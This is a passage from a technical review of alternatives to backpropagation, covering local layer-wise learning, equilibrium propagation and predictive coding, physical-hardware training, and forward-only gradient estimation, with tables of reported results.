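Mono-Forward's accuracy gain is real but may be specific to these networks. Spyra and Dzwinel added its extra losses to backpropagation without stopping any gradients, and accuracy on the CIFAR sets fell by 1.1 to 1.7 points. When they trained all the layers jointly and used Mono-Forward's final score matrix for the output, the network roughly matched or beat ordinary backpropagation. Stopping the gradients between layers added another 3.2 to 4.1 points. They suggest that training layer by layer reduces overfitting by restricting what each layer can learn.

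If that is right, other defences against overfitting might help backpropagation as much. The tuning covered only backpropagation's learning rate and weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. A language model in pretraining would also benefit little from such defences, since it sees most of its text only once.

The networks are also weak image classifiers. They take an image as a plain list of numbers, and they reached only 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with backpropagation, while a small convolutional network in the same study reached 85.6%. Spyra and Dzwinel did not test Mono-Forward on convolutional networks, but Gong and colleagues did, and found that it beat plain Forward-Forward and was competitive with several Forward-Forward variants.

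### When memory is saved

Measured memory use was lower than backpropagation's in only some cases, although discarding activations early should reduce it. Forward-Forward's peak memory was between 0.91 and 1.06 times backpropagation's. Mono-Forward used 27.5% less memory than backpropagation on the larger CIFAR-10 network and slightly more on the smaller networks, where its score matrices took up more memory than it saved.

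Even the 27.5% probably has little to do with activations. In that network, the activations for a batch of 128 images take about 5 MB, while the weights, their gradients and Adam's two running averages take over 200 MB. Most of the saving presumably comes from keeping gradients and averages for only one layer at a time. Large transformers have far more activations than weights, so discarding activations early could matter more there. When Gong and colleagues tested an MLP-Mixer, a deeper kind of image network, Mono-Forward needed only 31% of backpropagation's memory.

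### Accuracy and the number of separate blocks

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, measured directly what separation costs. They trained a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Forward-Forward's objective and varied only how many layers shared a gradient:

| Separate blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy | Independent directions in the error signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
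| 6 | 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 12 | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Splitting the network into single layers lowered the score by about 26 points, and the objective lowered it by another 7. Gong and colleagues found that the objective mattered more, but their network had only two hidden layers, so splitting it could do little harm.

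Wu and colleagues also trained transformers on web text, with each model's training tokens in proportion to its size. They compared backpropagation with Forward-Forward and with a classification loss at each layer, which is close to Mono-Forward's objective:

| Parameters | Layers | Perplexity, backpropagation | Perplexity, loss at each layer | Loss gap | Perplexity, Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
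| 7 million | 2 | 138 | 166 | 3.7% | 516 |
| 16 million | 4 | 68 | 84 | 5.0% | 313 |
| 30 million | 6 | 48 | 64 | 7.4% | 275 |
| 51 million | 8 | 39 | 54 | 8.9% | 256 |
| 124 million | 12 | 28 | 42 | 12.2% | 258 |

The gap more than tripled as the models grew. Under Kaplan's law, closing a 12.2% gap would take about ten times the compute. Forward-Forward stopped improving between 51 and 124 million parameters.

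On ImageNet, results are better when the network is split into a few large blocks. Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues' decoupled greedy learning (2020), a block-wise method, came close to backpropagation with convolutional networks. Lin and colleagues' learned feedback, which also gives each part of the network its own prediction to learn, came within about 8 points of backpropagation with ResNet-32 split into three parts.

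### Language models in two and four blocks

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test on language models. They trained Llama-style models of about 125 and 400 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, either whole or split into two or four blocks. Every block except the last learned to predict the next token through an auxiliary network, which was either a small feed-forward network or a transformer layer. In a third design, the first block also learned to predict the token after the next one.

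Auxiliary networks are expensive in language models. An image classifier with ten classes needs only ten scores per layer, but these models choose among 32,000 tokens, and every auxiliary network needs its own output matrix of that size. The table combines the extra operations with the compute that Kaplan's law requires to close the loss gap:

| Blocks | Auxiliary network | Loss gap, 125M | Loss gap, 400M | Extra operations, 400M | Total compute to match backpropagation, 400M |
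|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | feed-forward | 1.7% | 1.7% | 9% | 1.5× |
| 2 | transformer layer | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13% | 1.5× |
| 2 | transformer layer, two tokens ahead | 0.6% | 1.1% | 22% | 1.5× |
| 4 | feed-forward | 4.8% | 4.6% | 27% | 3.1× |
| 4 | transformer layer | 2.8% | 3.1% | 39% | 2.6× |
| 4 | transformer layer, first block two tokens ahead | 2.7% | 2.6% | 48% | 2.5× |

The gap more than doubled in every design when the number of blocks went from two to four. As the models grew, the four-block gap shrank in absolute terms, as Moon and colleagues report, but it barely changed as a share of the loss, and for the transformer layer that share grew. They ran each configuration only once, though most of the differences are much larger than the noise they measured.

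Local training could make up for some of this by running faster. Blocks on different chips send activations forward but no gradients back, which halves the traffic between them, and no chip waits for a backward pass. In a 2021 study by Michael Laskin and colleagues, local updates on ImageNet ran 8–41% faster than ordinary training split across chips in the same way. Moon and colleagues did not measure speed, but even a 41% gain would not make up for a 1.5-fold increase in compute. The case for local training is stronger on machines joined by slow internet connections, where communication takes much of the time.

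The per-chip figures also overstate the memory saving. With the transformer-layer design, splitting the 400-million-parameter model in four cut peak memory on the busiest chip from 29.2 to 15.7 GiB, but the four chips together used about 61 GiB. On a single chip, activation checkpointing can save more memory for at most a third more arithmetic, and it still computes the exact gradient.

A related method handles larger models by giving up strict locality. Sushma, Nagarsekar and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Chains with Trees*, arrange a network's blocks in a tree and add shortcut blocks that estimate the activations in the middle of the network before the layers below have run. Gradients still pass between levels of the tree, but a 36-layer network has only six levels. A GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17.87, against 15.83 for backpropagation, so its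 loss was 4.4% higher. The calculated ideal speedup is 6.2 times, which assumes enough chips to run every block on a level at once.

### The short-sightedness objection

A layer trained on its own loss learns whatever lowers that loss, so it can discard information that only later layers would use. In an image classifier, for example, an early layer might keep colour, which alone separates many classes, and drop the fine edges that later layers would need to distinguish similar animals. Backpropagation avoids this by using the error at the output to adjust the early layer, which can then learn the features that later layers need. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved that this problem prevents layer-by-layer training from matching joint training in some restricted kinds of network.

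In Moon and colleagues' four-block models, the later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions. This is consistent with the first block discarding information, but doesn't prove it, because the later blocks might have failed to use what the first block passed on.

Wu and colleagues give two further reasons for the gap with backpropagation. When all layers train at once, each layer's input keeps changing as the layers before it update. The error signals also become too alike, as the last column of their CIFAR-10 table shows. Muon-like updates, which counter this similarity, raised a three-layer Forward-Forward network's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%. Backpropagation reached 79.0% with the same updates, so the similarity explains only part of the gap.

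The most direct fix is to change the local loss so that it rewards keeping information. InfoPro (2021) also trains each block to keep enough information to reconstruct the input. Predicting two tokens ahead serves a similar purpose in language models, but Moon and colleagues found that it helped only in the first block. When they applied it to every block below the last, the four-block models did worse than with plain next-token prediction, perhaps because too few layers remained above to use the extra information.

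Other methods give each block information about later layers. AugLocal builds a layer's auxiliary network from a sample of the layers above it, and MAN uses a slowly updated copy of the next block's first layer. This brings back some of the communication between blocks that local learning was meant to remove. A stronger auxiliary network helps even without such copies. Moon and colleagues closed 22–41% of the gap by replacing the feed-forward auxiliary network with a transformer layer.

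*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) proposes wider layers, which have room to keep information that their own loss does not need. Mansur and Zylberberg trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, one layer at a time, then tested how well the features separated the classes. Making a four-layer network 32 times as wide raised accuracy by 14.8 points with layer-wise training and by 8.0 with backpropagation, and layer-wise training ended ahead. Part of that lead came from a late decline in backpropagation's accuracy. In eight-layer networks 16 times as wide, backpropagation still had the higher peak accuracy.

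The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a network 32 times as wide needs about 1,000 times as much. Even in the widest four-layer network, backpropagation reached the lower training loss, which matters for language models because their training loss directly measures how well they predict text.

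## Networks that learn by settling into equilibrium

A layer trained on its own loss can discard information that later layers need. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding avoid this by keeping a single loss at the network's output, but they update each weight using only signals from the two units it connects. The units influence one another until their activity stops changing, so an error at the output reaches the lower layers without a separate backward pass.

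### Activities, energy and equilibrium

An ordinary network computes each activity once, but in these networks the activities change over time while the weights stay fixed. An energy function assigns a number to every combination of activities, and the activities move in whatever direction lowers that number until they reach an equilibrium, where no small change would lower it further. This energy is a mathematical quantity, not the electricity a chip uses, although the two are related in some circuits.

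Take a single unit with activity h, input x and weight w, and the energy

E = ½h² − w·x·h.

The first term pulls the activity towards zero and the second pulls it in the direction of the weighted input. The energy is lowest at h = w·x, so the settled unit gives the same output as an ordinary linear unit. With x = 1 and w = 0.5, it settles at 0.5.

A network has an energy function of this kind if each connection has the same weight in both directions. John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory is the classic example. Montanari and colleagues explain that without this symmetry an energy function may not exist, and the network may never settle.

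### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. In the free phase, the network receives an input and settles, and its output units then give the prediction. In the nudged phase, the total energy becomes E + βC, where C is the loss for this input and β is a small number. The extra term pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each weight θ then changes by

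Δθ = −(η/β) · [∂E/∂θ (nudged) − ∂E/∂θ (free)],

where η is the learning rate and ∂E/∂θ is the rate at which the energy changes with that weight when the activities stay as they are. For two connected units with activities xᵢ and xⱼ in a Hopfield network, the formula becomes

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β) · (xᵢxⱼ in the nudged state − xᵢxⱼ in the free state).

The update needs only the activities of the two units that the weight connects, each measured twice.

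For the single unit above, suppose the target is 1 and the loss is ½(h − 1)². The true gradient for w is −0.5. With β = 0.1, the unit settles at 0.545 instead of 0.5, and the formula gives an estimate of −0.455, which is 9% too small. The error shrinks in proportion to β.

The centred version, which Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) used to train deep convolutional networks, also nudges the output away from the answer:

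gradient ≈ [∂E/∂θ (at +β) − ∂E/∂θ (at −β)] / 2β.

At β = −0.1 the unit settles at 0.444, and the centred estimate is −0.505, an error of 1%. This error shrinks with the square of β. Nudging each training example in only one direction, chosen at random, takes less computation. Each one-sided estimate is as far off as before, but the errors have opposite signs for the two directions and mostly cancel over many examples.

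### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain's cortex works. Each layer predicts the activity of the next layer, and the energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²,

where hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ is the computation that turns the activity of the layer below into a prediction. When only the input is fixed, the energy is lowest when every activity equals its prediction, which is the result of an ordinary forward pass. The free phase therefore needs no settling.

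Training usually fixes the output at the correct answer and lets the hidden layers settle in between. At equilibrium, the prediction errors εₖ = hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁) satisfy

εₖ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ εₖ₊₁,

where Jₖ₊₁ holds the derivatives of the upper layer's prediction with respect to the activity below it. Backpropagation computes its error signals with the same rule. The difference is that predictive coding takes the derivatives and the layer inputs from the settled activities, which have moved away from those of the forward pass.

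A network with an input of 1 and weights of 0.5 and 2 outputs 1. If the target is 2, backpropagation changes the lower weight four times as much as the upper one. Predictive coding fixes the output at 2, and the hidden unit settles at 0.9 instead of 0.5, which leaves errors of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to its input times the error at the unit it feeds, so the lower weight changes only 2.2 times as much as the upper one. If the output is moved only slightly towards 2, the ratio is close to four, as in backpropagation.

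### When the updates match backpropagation

Equilibrium propagation gives the exact gradient if the network has settled completely, the equilibrium is stable (a small nudge moves it only a little), and the strength of the nudge, β, approaches zero. Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time* that the method's updates match those from backpropagation through every step of settling when the network settles under a constant input. Researchers at the company Zyphra, in *equilibrium propagation beyond energy based models*, have extended the method to some systems that no single energy function describes, including ones with amplifying components.

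Predictive coding reaches the same limit when the output is only nudged toward the answer. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that when training fixes the output at the answer, the updates lower the network's energy, which differs from the loss. Some researchers see this as an advantage when learning from a continuing stream of data, because it may reduce interference between old and new examples. But it is a source of error if the method is meant to reproduce dense training with fewer resources.

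### ImageNet in 2026

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the two methods. They gave a 10-layer convolutional network the energy function of predictive coding and trained it with nudges, for 50 passes over 1.28 million full-size photos. Earlier tests of either method had used smaller versions of ImageNet. In the table, top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, and top-1 error counts only its best guess:

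| Training method | Top-5 error | Top-1 error | Time on one A100 GPU | Estimated matrix products per layer and update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 12.20% | 32.35% | 36 hours | 3 |
| Equilibrium propagation, random direction | 14.02% | 34.73% | 10 days | 22 |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 13.23% | 33.81% | 18 days | 43 |

The centred version lost about 1.5 points of top-1 accuracy, compared with about 8 points for Lin and colleagues' learned feedback on a different network. It took 12 times as long as backpropagation, and so used 12 times the energy if the GPU drew the same power in both runs.

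Most of the extra time comes from arithmetic. Each nudged phase takes ten rounds of settling, and each round needs at least one product with a layer's weights and one with their transpose. Two nudged phases take 40 products per layer, and the forward pass and weight updates add three more. Backpropagation takes three per layer, so the estimated ratio is 43 to 3, close to the measured slowdown. Kerjan and colleagues expect compiled code to be faster, but compiling would not remove the extra products.

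The amount of computation relative to backpropagation also grows with depth. The nudge starts at the output and, in this scheme, moves down two layers per round, so it needs at least five rounds to reach the bottom of a 10-layer network. In tests on a 5-layer network, the best number of rounds was about the number of layers. In a language model with 30 blocks of at least two layers each, the nudge would need at least 30 rounds. With 30 rounds, the centred version would take about 40 times as many matrix products as backpropagation.

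The experiments also support the theory about small nudges. On CIFAR-100, fixing the output partway towards the answer worked as well as nudging it through the loss. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, nudging with the usual classification loss was clearly better than fixing the output, except when all the nudges went towards the answer.

Kerjan and colleagues conclude that equilibrium propagation may be hard to scale in other physical systems more because of those systems than because of the learning method. The evidence on gradient quality at ten layers supports them. Depth is less settled, since *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs* reports that vanishing gradients had limited earlier work on recurrent networks to shallow designs.

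### Faster simulation of predictive coding

*ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary simulations of predictive coding become so slow in deep networks. Each simulation step moves every activity by a small fraction λ of its energy gradient, typically 0.01 to 0.1. A signal from the output is multiplied by λ at every layer it crosses. With λ = 0.1, it is a hundred million times smaller after eight layers, too small to change a 32-bit number near 1. Lower layers can therefore stay untrained even though the simulation appears to have settled. Deep nonlinear networks took more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

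ePC adjusts the prediction errors instead of the activities. It runs a forward pass that adds the current error at each layer, then uses automatic differentiation to find how every error should change. The signal therefore reaches all layers at full strength in one step. Both approaches reach the same equilibrium, but ePC got there more than 100 times faster in a 20-layer linear network.

The accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows how much the slow settling had cost:

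| Network | Ordinary predictive coding | ePC | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG-7 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| VGG-9 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

(The ordinary ResNet-18 figure comes from an earlier study, because training was unstable in these experiments.)

ePC cannot make training cheaper than backpropagation on a GPU. Automatic differentiation is the same calculation that backpropagation uses, so each ePC step costs about as much as a full forward and backward pass. The first step already gives backpropagation's error signals multiplied by a constant, and any further steps cost extra. Goemaere and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also report that the best settings in their experiments were the ones that made predictive coding approximate backpropagation. They present ePC mainly as a tool for testing designs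 before anyone builds analog hardware for them.

### Image generation with PotentialEP

*PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) applies equilibrium propagation to Energy Matching, a model that generates images. The model's network assigns each image a single number, the potential, which is low for realistic images. Generation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels over many steps to lower the potential. Each step needs the gradient of the potential with respect to the pixels, which normally takes a backward pass.

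Gower turned the network into a predictive coding network and added a small constant push to its output. As the network settles, the push produces prediction errors that spread down to the pixels. The errors there equal the gradient multiplied by a known constant, so settling replaces the backward pass.

Training is harder because the loss depends on this gradient, while equilibrium propagation can only train the position where a system settles. Gower solves this by attaching the pixels to their starting values with a mathematical spring. The distance the spring stretches is proportional to the gradient, so training the settled position also trains the gradient.

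The resulting updates had a gradient alignment of 0.9998 with backpropagation. A model with 50 million parameters reached an FID of 3.64 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.54 for the backpropagation version. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by about 0.2, so the two results are indistinguishable. Each method had only one complete run. A step of equilibrium propagation took about 16 times as much GPU compute as a step of backpropagation. Gower also used an ordinary copy of the network to draw some of the training samples, because settling for each of them would have taken too much compute.

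Gower tested generation but not training on 32 × 32 pixel images from ImageNet. Models that other researchers had trained with backpropagation had an FID of 6.78 when generating images by settling and 6.75 when generating them in the ordinary way. Any saving from generating images on settling hardware would therefore not depend on training with equilibrium propagation.

The method also needs fairly precise arithmetic, because the update is a small difference between two states. Gower's GPU used TF32, a mode that multiplies with ten mantissa bits. With a weak nudge, gradient alignment was 0.77 in TF32 and 1.0000 in 64-bit arithmetic. Making the nudge 100 times stronger raised alignment in TF32 to 0.9998, but much stronger nudges made the gradient wrong even in 64-bit. BF16 and FP4 are less precise than TF32, so equilibrium propagation would probably be hard to combine with the number formats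 that save the most on GPUs.

### Compared with a language model

The ImageNet network has about 63 million parameters, calculated from its list of layers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has nearly 9,000 times as many. Training Ultra took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counted the same way, training the ImageNet network with backpropagation took about 3 × 10¹⁸, roughly two million times fewer.

Language models also depend on attention, which multiplies activities by other activities instead of by fixed weights. Gower removed attention and a form of normalization from the image model because both are awkward in analog circuits, and a wider version still reached an FID of 3.51 when trained with backpropagation. Language models probably could not do without attention as easily. The Energy Transformer instead gives attention an energy function, but its original form is not directly compatible with equilibrium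 propagation. *Training a Convergent Energy Transformer with Equilibrium Propagation*, presented at a 2026 workshop, is an early attempt to make the two compatible.

### Letting a circuit do the settling

On a GPU, settling makes these methods slower than backpropagation. The argument for them is that a physical system settles by itself. In a network of ordinary resistors with fixed input voltages, the remaining voltages take the values that minimise the total power the resistors give off as heat. Half of that power can serve as the energy function, with the conductance g of each resistor as a weight. Equilibrium propagation then gives

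Δg = −(η/2β) · (V² nudged − V² free),

where V is the voltage across that resistor. If the nudge lowers the voltage, the conductance should rise. A resistor also conducts equally well in both directions, so the symmetry that other hardware has to engineer comes free.

Such a circuit would store its weights where it uses them, which avoids moving data between memory and processor. It would also settle without repeated rounds of updates, since all its parts change at once.

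Researchers have built small versions. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes resistor networks, arrays of memristors (resistors whose resistance an electrical pulse can change) and an experiment on a D-Wave machine, which searches for low-energy states of two-valued units. The machine learned to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as software.

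The memristor and D-Wave experiments stored the free and nudged states in external memory to compare them. According to Momeni and colleagues, equilibrium propagation saves energy only if it runs without external memory or digital processing. Some resistor networks avoid the memory by using two copies of the circuit, one free and one nudged, so that the voltages across matching resistors can be compared directly. This doubles the hardware, and any mismatch between the copies' components causes an error in the gradient.

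Coupled oscillators, including optical ones, can settle into low-energy patterns, and *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) applies the centred form of equilibrium propagation to oscillator machines. Hamiltonian echo backpropagation instead uses waves that do not settle. A signal wave and a second wave that carries the weights travel together through a material that must absorb almost no energy. The system adds the error to the signal, then reverses both waves in time and sends them back. The weight wave returns changed in the direction of the gradient. Either approach would move more of the training off the GPU than the optical random projections, which left the forward pass and the weight updates to it.

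The networks that researchers have built in hardware are different from those that scale best in simulation. The large 2026 results used predictive coding, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their network could run efficiently in hardware. Predictive coding needs a separate feedback path that matches the forward path. If the two paths stop matching, the system may no longer lower any energy, and the theory behind the updates fails. Gower's simulations included neither analog noise nor this mismatch.

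### Energy claims

The large savings quoted for physical training are projections, and some of them apply only to running a finished model:

| System | Energy compared with a GPU | Applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memristor arrays | up to 10,000 times less | training | projection from a small experiment |
| EqSpike, a version with units that communicate in pulses | up to 100 times less | training | projection from simulations |
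| EqSpike | up to 1,000 times less | inference | projection from simulations |
| Optical hardware for current language models | about 100 times less | inference | projection |
| Equilibrium propagation simulated on an A100 | about 12 times more | training | measured time, assuming equal power |

*Energy-Based Learning Algorithms* (2023) and the review by Momeni and colleagues both cite the same 2023 memristor experiment by Su-in Yi and colleagues for the 10,000-fold figure, so they are not independent evidence. The simulations in *EqSpike* reached 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, a task on which even simple networks do well. None of these projections comes from measuring a complete machine, including its converters, control electronics and memory, while it trained a network to the same accuracy as a GPU.

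The optical inference projection is based on the argument that, at a fixed output precision, the light needed to multiply two lists of numbers and add up the results stays about the same however long the lists are. The light energy per multiplication therefore falls as models grow, while a digital chip uses a fixed amount for each one. The projection includes the energy used to load inputs and weights from memory, and the energy advantage over digital chips could grow to 10,000-fold or more for models far larger than today's. The projection does not cover the weight changes that training also requires.

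### The physical-networks review

In the version of their review published in *Nature* in September 2025, Momeni and colleagues conclude that no method had been shown to scale to large models with the performance of backpropagation. The 2026 results do not change this for hardware, because both were simulations on GPUs. Momeni and colleagues also judge that no known method fully achieves any of the three properties of an ideal training method: needing no mathematical model of the device, using less time and energy than training an ordinary network to the same accuracy, and tolerating noise, drift and differences between copies of the device.

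The reviewers nevertheless think that physical networks could probably allow much larger models, "with enough research". One reason is that the energy argument for light becomes stronger as models grow. They also expect training to benefit from effects that inference does not use, such as physical processes that update the weights directly. New methods are appearing quickly, and each makes different compromises, so the best choice may vary with the device. The reviewers argue that transformers succeeded partly because they suit digital chips, so a different kind of model might suit physical hardware better.

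The last argument also makes the claim harder to test, since a new device would need a new model whose abilities nobody knows yet. The reviewers think a commercial physical system would need to be thousands, perhaps millions, of times more energy-efficient than digital hardware, because digital hardware keeps improving and has decades of software behind it.

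## Estimating the gradient from forward passes alone

Equilibrium propagation needs a network that can settle and connections that carry signals both ways. Other methods need only a measurable loss, so they work on any system that has one, including an optical chip or a program that has no derivatives. They change something in the network at random, run the network forward again, and check whether the loss went up or down. But each measurement gives a single number, while the gradient has one entry for every weight.

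### Slopes along random directions

Suppose a network has two weights and an unknown gradient of (3, 4). The software randomly picks 1 or −1 for each weight and gets the direction (1, 1). It measures the loss with both weights 0.001 higher and again with both 0.001 lower. The difference, divided by 0.002, is 7, the slope of the loss in that direction. Multiplying the slope by the direction gives an estimate of the gradient, (7, 7). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of −1 and gives the estimate (−1, 1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 4).

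A zeroth-order method uses only loss values, as in this example. Forward-mode automatic differentiation gets the slope by calculus instead. Along with each activation, the software computes how fast it changes in the chosen direction, so a single pass gives the slope of 7 exactly. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, estimate that this takes about as much compute as one forward pass. The software doesn't have to keep anything in memory for a backward pass, but every operation in the network must have a derivative.

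Evolution strategies are zeroth-order methods that estimate each gradient from a large number of random perturbations, called the population. They run a slightly altered copy of the network for each perturbation and move the weights towards the copies that did well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain that this lowers the average loss over nearby networks. That average changes smoothly even where the loss itself jumps, so the method can train networks that have no useful gradient.

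All three methods multiply a slope by a random direction, so they share the same source of error.

### How well a random estimate points downhill

For directions made of +1s and −1s, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, give the expected squared error of the average over n directions as

(d − 1)/n · ‖g‖²,

where g is the true gradient and d is the number of weights. With two weights and one direction, the error should be as long as the gradient itself. The estimate (7, 7) misses (3, 4) by (4, 3), and both (4, 3) and (3, 4) have length 5.

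The errors average to zero, so the part of the estimate that lies along g stays about as long as g. The error adds length in other directions, and the squared length of the whole estimate is about (1 + d/n)‖g‖². The gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, is therefore about

1/√(1 + d/n) = √(n/(n + d)).

For a small language model with 37.7 million weights, 1,000 random directions give an alignment of about 0.005. Better estimates need far more directions:

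| Alignment | Directions for 37.7 million weights | Directions for 550 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 million | 5.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 12.6 million | 183 billion |
| 0.9 | 161 million | 2.3 trillion |

The last column has the weight count of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each direction takes two forward passes, while backpropagation gets an alignment of 1 with the compute of three forward passes.

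Using fewer directions per update does not reduce the total of about 2d forward passes, because halving the directions doubles the number of updates needed. With a well-chosen step size, the loss reduction from an update, as a fraction of that from an exact-gradient update, is roughly the square of its alignment. At an alignment of 0.005, matching one backpropagation update therefore takes about 38,000 updates of 2,000 forward passes each. Each pass also takes more compute as the model grows, and Chaubard and colleagues conclude that compute per update must grow with the square of the model's size to keep the error constant.

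Measurements agree with the formula. In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) tracked a six-layer image classifier with 7 or 8 million weights. One random direction gave an average alignment of 0.0003, and the formula predicts 0.0003 to 0.0004.

The estimate of 2d passes is pessimistic in assuming that all directions matter equally. Singhal and colleagues point out that the gradients of real networks tend to lie in a much smaller set of directions. This probably explains why forward-only methods do better at fine-tuning a trained model than at training one from scratch.

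### Low-rank noise in EGGROLL

Running a million altered copies of a network would normally require a million sets of random weight changes. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each set has 16.8 million numbers, and the chip would spend most of its time generating and moving them.

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues introduced, builds each change from two random lists, a and b. The change to the weight in row i and column j is aᵢ times bⱼ, so 8,192 random numbers cover the whole matrix. The software also never has to build the changed matrix. For an input x, the altered layer's output is

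Wx + σ · a · (b · x),

where σ sets the size of the noise. The GPU computes Wx for all the copies in one large matrix product and adds a small correction for each. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference and was more than 100 times as fast as older evolution strategies for large networks and populations.

Such a pattern looks like a poor substitute for 16.8 million independent numbers, but it loses almost no accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the expected squared error for an m × n matrix and N directions as

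(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N · ‖g‖²,

where r is the number of pairs of lists that make up each change. Fully independent noise gives (mn + 1)/N. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and one pair of lists, the extra error is 0.098%. The reason is that a trial returns a single slope however elaborate the direction is. Nearly all the error comes from the 16.8 million weights that each slope has to stand for.

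Kaya and Hashemi also found that if the noise is large enough to span a region where the loss curves in complicated ways, the average update may no longer follow the gradient of any loss. They constructed an example in which the updates push the weights away from the best solution. The effect disappears for quadratic losses and shrinks as the noise gets smaller.

EGGROLL made pretraining from random weights possible on a small scale. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a recurrent language model whose numbers were all 8-bit integers, with populations of up to 1,048,576 and 16 text sequences per update. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a 32-bit transformer trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent. That baseline is weak because developers train transformers with Adam or similar optimizers. The two models also had different architectures.

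### Guessing fewer numbers

Low-rank noise makes each direction cheaper but leaves d unchanged. Other methods reduce the number of quantities that the random directions have to cover.

Node perturbation, an old method, perturbs activations instead of weights. A linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but only 1,000 outputs for each token. The method adds noise to the outputs and uses the change in loss to estimate δ, the error signal at the layer's output. The weight gradient for that token is δ times the layer's input, which the forward pass has already computed. In the ideal case, 64 perturbations give an alignment of √(64/1,064) = 0.25 for the activations, compared with 0.008 for the weights. Summing the contributions of different tokens also partly cancels their errors.

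Singhal and colleagues found such a gain in their image classifier, where perturbing activations gave an average alignment of 0.016, about 50 times that of perturbing weights. But *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that weaken the advantage. If only the total loss of a batch is measured, noise on one example hides the effect of noise on another. Perturbing many layers at once causes the same problem. The advantage also shrinks when the network reuses weights in many places, as image networks do.

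Qin and Huang reduced d by computing part of the gradient exactly. In a small language model, the output layer can hold most of the weights, and its gradient follows from a short formula that needs no backward pass through the rest of the network. They trained a 16-million-parameter GPT-2-style model in which that layer held 80% of the parameters, and used forward-mode slopes for the remaining 20%:

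| Training method | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Exact output layer, forward-mode for the rest with a reduced learning rate | 387 |
| Exact output layer, all other layers left at random values | 668 |
| Exact output layer, forward-mode for the rest with the ordinary learning rate | 1,733 |
| Forward-mode for all weights | 2,885 |

With the ordinary learning rate, training the lower layers made the model worse than leaving them at their random initial values. Qin and Huang attribute this to Adam, which scales every weight's update to a similar size even when the gradient estimate is almost all noise. Cutting the learning rate for those layers to 3% of its usual value fixed this. The best forward-mode run still had a loss 19% above backpropagation's, and each step took 3.2 times as long, though it used 35% less memory.

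### Separate losses for separate experts

SOMA, a design that Chaubard and colleagues published in September 2026, divides the model into several small recurrent networks, called experts. Each expert trains on its own cluster of web text and has its own loss. A router later chooses up to four experts for each text and averages their predictions.

Giving each expert its own loss reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If four experts shared one loss and the software perturbed all of them at once, a drop in the loss could come from any of the four. With separate losses, only perturbations to an expert's own weights affect its loss, so the squared error should be a quarter as large. The researchers measured a 4.02-fold reduction. The drawback is that the experts can't learn from one another's text.

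Two experts with 8.44 million parameters in total reached a loss of 1.76 per byte after about 150 GPU-hours of training. Single networks of that size reached 2.00 to 2.11 with ordinary random directions, and the researchers' version of EGGROLL reached 2.21. The ranking was the same on text from a different source.

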